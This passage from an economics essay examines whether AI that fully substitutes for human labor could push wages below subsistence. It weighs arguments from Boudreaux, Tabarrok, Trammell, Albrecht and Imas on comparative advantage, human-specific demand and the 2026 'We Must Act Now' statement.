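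Barnett likewise replies that comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but sets no lower limit on what either side earns. He guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He argues that technology can't improve forever, since even 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹. That is surely right, but it tells us little about this century. His more immediate worry is that AI will multiply faster than railroads, factories and other physical capital.

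Smith denies that cheap computing defeats his argument. He says that the richer AI makes society, the more valuable AI's best uses become, so using it for lesser tasks stays expensive. This holds while computing power is scarce, and Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. But when firms can keep making more of something, competition tends to push its price towards the cost of making it. Smith doubts that they can make enough, because the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. However, each new factory also produces far more computing power than the last, and the cost of computing has fallen. The price of AI that can do a worker's task limits that worker's pay, and for a fixed level of performance this price is dropping very quickly.

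Smith also takes the comparison with horses seriously. He writes that horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed city land for stables and people's time for their care, and both had become more valuable in other uses. Horses were replaced even though the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. For people, he thinks the scarce resources would be energy and land, and he now favors laws to stop data centers from taking too much of either.

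In defense, Tabarrok argues that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is not one for people. A perfect substitute, in his sense, replaces a worker at the same rate in every task, so an AI worth ten programmers would also be worth ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Economists find that even college graduates are imperfect substitutes for people without degrees. But the AI in the table is also an imperfect substitute, worth 100 people at making A and only 10 at making B, and the worker still goes hungry. Tabarrok accepts that imperfect substitution alone does not guarantee good wages.

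Tabarrok's worst case is a fairly expensive robot with human-like intelligence that takes many jobs and does little to speed up technological progress. This is close to the robot Boudreaux finds reassuring. Boudreaux thinks robots are safer for workers the more they resemble people, while Tabarrok thinks the opposite, because workers and robots that differ can specialize in different things. Tabarrok has the better argument about pay, since competition from workers' closest substitutes is usually what lowers wages.

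### What people have that horses lacked

People can own capital, use tools, vote and choose what to buy. Some of these advantages protect wages and others protect only income, though optimists often list them together.

Owning capital protects income, as in Hanson's model. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) relies on this point when it predicts that full automation will make wages collapse and most people much better off. Barnett wrote it with two co-founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. The prediction works for people who own enough capital, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned little more than 5 percent of its wealth.

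Much like Lemieux, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *In Praise of Job Destruction* (Fake Nous) that people without robots could keep trading with one another, which horses could not have done. But his argument has the same weakness as Restrepo's imagined zone without AGI, because farmers who rent their fields might have to outbid a data center for them.

Tools can protect wages. Tabarrok points out that farmers still earn a living despite cheap food because tractors let them grow more of it, and a horse can't drive a tractor. Under full substitution, though, a machine can drive the tractor too, and investors will put their money into whichever earns more, tools for workers or machines that replace them. In the discussion below *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, its author sketches a model of this choice. With the usual textbook numbers, wages fall unless the technology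 that helps people work improves at least a third as fast as the technology that replaces them. If the first improves by 2 percent a year and the second by 10 percent, wages fall by about 2 percent a year.

Voters can protect either income or wages. A "robot dividend" would protect income. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest it could work like the yearly dividend that Alaska pays every eligible resident from its oil fund, which came to $1,884 in 2014. Laws that reserve certain jobs for people would protect the wages of those who have them. Smith's limits on data centers would keep food and energy cheap enough for people on low wages to buy. Boudreaux would presumably dislike most of these measures, since he and Selgin blame unemployment on laws that interfere with pay.

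The freedom to choose what to buy protects wages directly if people prefer to buy from other people. Unlike horses, which could not hire each other, a person who gets rich from AI can still pay for a human teacher or cook.

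## Whether unmet wants guarantee work for people

Boudreaux argues that people will still have jobs unless AI satisfies every want. That claim is much broader than saying a machine can't take a job when the employer insists on a human, as a rich person might when hiring a cook.

### When machines cost less than a person needs to live

Wants could also remain unmet when machines can do any job for less than a person needs to live on. Suppose a machine that can do any job costs $20 a day to run, because energy and land are scarce, and a person needs $50 a day for food and housing. Customers will use a machine for every task worth more than $20 a day to them. Tasks worth less than that will stay undone, and there could be an endless number of them. But an entrepreneur who hired a person for one of these could only pay less than $20 a day. Nobody would pay a person more than $20 a day for the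 more valuable tasks either, since a machine does them for that.

In this example, scarcity persists and many wants go unmet, as Boudreaux expects, yet nobody can live on their pay. So the premise that unmet wants lead entrepreneurs to hire people fails, at least if a job must pay enough to live on. The premise would hold if machines stayed expensive enough, or if customers refused to accept a machine for some tasks. Boudreaux could reply that a job paying $15 a day is still a job, but that would not reassure the newspaper reader he was answering, who was worried about income.

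Low wages would do little harm if everyone owned a share of the machines, and of the land and energy they use. If a few people own them, everyone who lives by working bears the loss. They would want food as much as ever, but an entrepreneur earns nothing by meeting the wants of someone who can't pay. Boudreaux answers that prices would fall to zero, but they don't here because running a machine still costs $20.

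University of Chicago economist Alex Imas describes how narrow ownership could shrink the economy. The owners might already have all they want, while displaced workers have no money to spend. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this unlikely in rich countries because the rich will keep finding new things to want from other people. He is less hopeful about poor countries that depend on producing standardized goods for rich ones.

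### Wants for a human being

The best free-market repair of the argument is that some wants are for a human being. A concert by human performers needs human performers, however well robots can play. The economist Philip Trammell works out how much this could matter in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), although he ends up doubting that it will. He imagines people whose satisfaction is

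u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so these people could live well without any human services at all.

But each extra unit of machine-made goods is worth less to buyers than the one before, while the supply of human work stays fixed. Prices depend on what one more unit is worth to the buyer. With one unit of human services per person, workers get 9 percent of all spending when there is also one unit of machine-made goods, 52 percent when there are five, and 99 percent when there are ten. So a mild taste for human company could keep almost everyone in well-paid work if machine-made goods become plentiful and people tire of them. Trammell notes that most growth models leave out this effect because they combine all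 goods into a single "output" and treat rich and poor people as dividing their spending in the same way.

### Albrecht's lower bound

In Economic Forces, Brian Albrecht argues that demand for human labor would reach zero only if none of the money people spend paid for human work at any point in the supply chain. Buying a cup of coffee pays the barista, the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and the people who built the truck. If AI makes the coffee cheaper, customers will spend the savings on something else, which would also have to be produced without human labor.

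So far, as goods have become cheaper, people have spent much of the savings on services, which pay a larger share of their value to workers. Software has not driven workers out either. Industries that buy the most software relative to their size pay 67 percent of their value to workers, compared with 55 percent in industries that buy the least. But software could do only part of the work during this period, so this evidence has the same limit as Boudreaux's tractor example.

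Albrecht then supposes that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy completely. If the other 15 percent of spending goes to things that are at least 30 percent human labor, the labor share S is

S ≥ 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045,

or at least 4.5 percent. That sounds terrible, but it could still mean good pay if the economy grew enough. American workers now receive a little over half of national income, so their total pay would match today's once the economy was about twelve times as large. At 2 percent growth a year, that would take about 125 years. At 18 percent, the rate that Korinek and Suh's economy eventually reaches after full automation, it would take 15. Workers would be better off than today from then on, unless housing and other things that depend on land had become much more expensive.

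The 4.5 percent is calculated from two numbers that Albrecht made up to illustrate his point, so it isn't a reliable estimate. His examples of work that might survive include live performance and therapy, but also surgery and the skilled trades. If machines were safer surgeons, far fewer people would pay extra for a human surgeon than for a human singer. If AI could fully substitute for human labor, only spending by people who specifically want a human would count toward the 15 percent. Albrecht accepts that a perfect substitute for human labor would take all the work, so his argument is that AI won't be one.

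### Experiments on exclusivity and human-made art

Imas gives a reason to think demand for human workers could be large. He expects workers to move into what he calls the relational sector, where the worker is part of what the customer pays for, as with nurses, teachers, therapists and performers. By his count, such sectors already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much overall as those in the bottom fifth, but the ratio is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

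His explanation is that people want what others can't have, and no amount of production can satisfy that desire for everyone. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested this with 118 people from a university pool. Each had earned $15 in another task and could spend it on a custom T-shirt. They wrote down the most they would pay, and anyone who bid more than a randomly drawn price got the shirt at that price, so they had no reason to bid low. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar between one and three people from buying. The median bid among those who could still buy was $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions where nobody was barred.

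In a later online study, 100 people bid on a print of a painting by one of the researchers. Their median bid was 50 percent higher when only 60 of them, chosen at random, could buy it. Imas writes in his essay that willingness to pay roughly doubled. The median in the T-shirt study did roughly double, but the average rose by only about half.

Another of the experiments, in which 274 people bid in auctions, helps explain why. Barring people at random raised the bids, but barring those who had said they wanted the shirt least had much less effect. Bidders seem to have valued having something that others wanted but could not get.

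None of this requires a human maker. A factory without workers could print a single T-shirt and never print another. The experiments support Boudreaux's claim that people will always want more, but they don't show that other people will supply it.

In newer work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints that came with different descriptions of how much AI had contributed. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44 percent and of AI-generated prints by 21 percent. Imas thinks buyers see anything made by AI as easy to copy, whatever the seller promises. But exclusivity still made the AI prints more valuable, and buyers' preference for human art may not extend to all the other work people now do for a living.

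People may also overstate how much they care whether a person did the work. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 people judge a short story, telling some that a person had written it and others that AI had. According to a summary on WordDisk, almost 40 percent said they would have paid less for a story by AI, but those told that AI wrote the story did not actually pay less or spend less time reading it. Readers usually don't meet a story's author, though, so people might care much more about who nurses them or teaches their children.

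Live events are more encouraging. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) reports that a record 159 million fans went to shows by the concert company Live Nation in 2025. But concerts are a small part of the economy. By Trammell's figures, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American output, and wages in those industries come to less than 0.6 percent.

### Whether the demand would last

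Trammell expects the taste for human work to slow the fall in the labor share but not stop it. One reason is that many other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts and patented products. People and governments will also keep spending to beat each other in lawsuits, advertising and war, where extra resources stay useful to one side if the other side has more too. The very rich may compete over who owns the most productive companies instead of who employs the most servants.

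He also points out that enjoying human work takes time. People who go to a concert give up other ways to spend the evening, and machines could make those alternatives extremely good. Many people already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber, and Trammell thinks rich people with that preference would not take the Uber even if it were free. This threatens pay as well as the labor share, because nobody can earn a living from a service that customers wouldn't accept for free.

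Trammell's main argument is that new products could draw spending away from human work. Original Coca-Cola had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, although many people are loyal to it and the company can choose how much to sell. Other firms kept inventing drinks that some customers liked better. Trammell also imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. AI could invent new products much faster than people have, and Trammell doubts that being human would protect workers any better than being the original protected Coke. He grants that people still pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, and that this might never change.

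Albrecht takes this seriously but replies that new products would have to draw spending away from every kind of human work at once. He and Imas both cite a study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri of how spending moved from farm products to manufactured goods and then to services. In the study, rising incomes explain more than 75 percent of the shift and changing prices explain the rest. Albrecht concludes that people buy more services mostly because they are richer, so they would want even more if AI made them rich.

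In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell answers that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human-made things since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than people then, yet they still spend almost none of their income on human performers. A survey of what today's rich buy can't settle this, because rich and poor today choose from the same products. Trammell's argument seems stronger on the labor share. Joachim Hubmer's research on American spending also supports it. He finds that richer households do favor labor-intensive goods, but that technology has reduced the labor share anyway.

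This does not refute Albrecht's point about pay. Trammell himself says wages would rise in the most straightforward models of full automation, though he thinks they could also fall to zero. Much depends on how many wants are specifically for a person's work. If the wages of all workers made up as small a share of the economy as wages in arts and entertainment do today, the economy would need to be almost 90 times its present size before average pay recovered. Even then, most workers could earn much less than the average, because a few famous performers might earn most of the money.

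### Paying for someone to answer for the result

Mises Wire's *The Robot Won't Take Your Job. The Government Might* gives a different reason why clients might need people. In response to the objection that AI could replace general intelligence itself, leaving displaced workers nowhere to go, it argues that clients pay for accountability as well as skill. A surgeon who makes a bad mistake can lose her license and livelihood, and a lawyer who gives bad advice loses future business, but an AI has no stake in the outcome and can't be ruined by a mistake.

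This argument does not depend on anyone enjoying human company, so it supports Boudreaux better than the example of concerts does. But an AI has an owner who can be ruined. A company that runs driverless taxis can pay for its crashes and lose its customers. Someone has to answer for the result, but one firm can answer for a million machines, and its shareholders receive the reward for taking that risk. A large company also has much more money than a surgeon to compensate an injured patient. According to the article, the argument might fail if AI systems could own things and suffer losses, but ownership by companies may already be enough to make it fail.

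Albrecht makes a related point about surgery, aviation and structural engineering, where one error can destroy the value of all the other work. Clients in these fields care about the cost of a result that works, so human supervision is worth paying for even if AI is very cheap. This protects people's jobs only as long as their supervision prevents errors. If a machine makes fewer mistakes without supervision, then by the same reasoning clients are better off leaving it alone.

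Governments could still require a licensed person to sign off on the work, which would protect some jobs. But this is an awkward defense of the Mises Wire article's position, because the article also calls for abolishing licensing rules that keep workers out of new fields.

### Free-market economists and "We Must Act Now"

Boudreaux's colleagues Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok both signed the July 2026 statement that Korinek helped organize. It had more than 200 signers at its release and almost 2,000 two days later, according to Axios (2026). The statement, only a few sentences long, warns that AI could bring "large-scale job displacement" as well as much higher living standards, and calls for institutions to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans". Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia at the AI company Anthropic, added that societies had decades to adapt to steam,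 electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

People could sign this statement without expecting AI to replace human workers entirely. In a talk described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), Cowen predicts that AI will radically change jobs and status without causing mass unemployment. He expects human bottlenecks to limit the rise in annual growth to about half a percentage point, from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. He may therefore agree with Boudreaux about jobs but disagree about whether to prepare for trouble.

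The statement's free-market critics have mostly argued from history or about the role of government. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution ridiculed the idea that policymakers should act before they know what AI will do. On a Cato Institute podcast, he says that monks after the printing press, wagon drivers after the steam engine and farmers after the tractor all "found other things to do". (He says 70 percent of Americans worked on farms in 1900, but Imas and the Mises Wire article both give about 40 percent.) Asked whether this time might be different, he says it is always possible but nobody knows, and that governments can react if problems appear.

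Cochrane distinguishes wages from jobs, which Boudreaux's letters about unmet wants do not. He says the long-run issue is wages, and points out that India has far more jobs than the United States because it has far more people, but its wages are much lower. What happens to wages is also the right question to ask about full substitution. But his optimism about wages rests on AI making people more productive and on higher pay for those who know how to use it, so it assumes that AI still needs people to use it.

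Basharzad's reply for the Foundation for Economic Education mentions David Ricardo's 1821 chapter on machinery only as proof that free-market economists have long been prone to pessimism, without saying where Ricardo's reasoning went wrong. The reply rests on present-day statistics, and Pethokoukis's *AI and Jobs* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, likewise forecasts disruption within the kind of changing labor market that workers already know. Albrecht and the Mises Wire article do not reply to the statement, but they do more to explain why people might still find paid work if machines became as capable as humans.

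David Henderson argued in 2017 that there is no limit to the work people can do. He now agrees that AI could displace workers on a large scale, which is consistent with his earlier view if they find other jobs. In *This is something*, he objects to the word "steer" in the AI open letter because it sounds to him like government control. Andrew McAfee also declined to sign the letter, but he has no doubts about the technology. In Geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he writes that he would have used a stronger verb than "may" in the letter's sentence about AI becoming radically more powerful.
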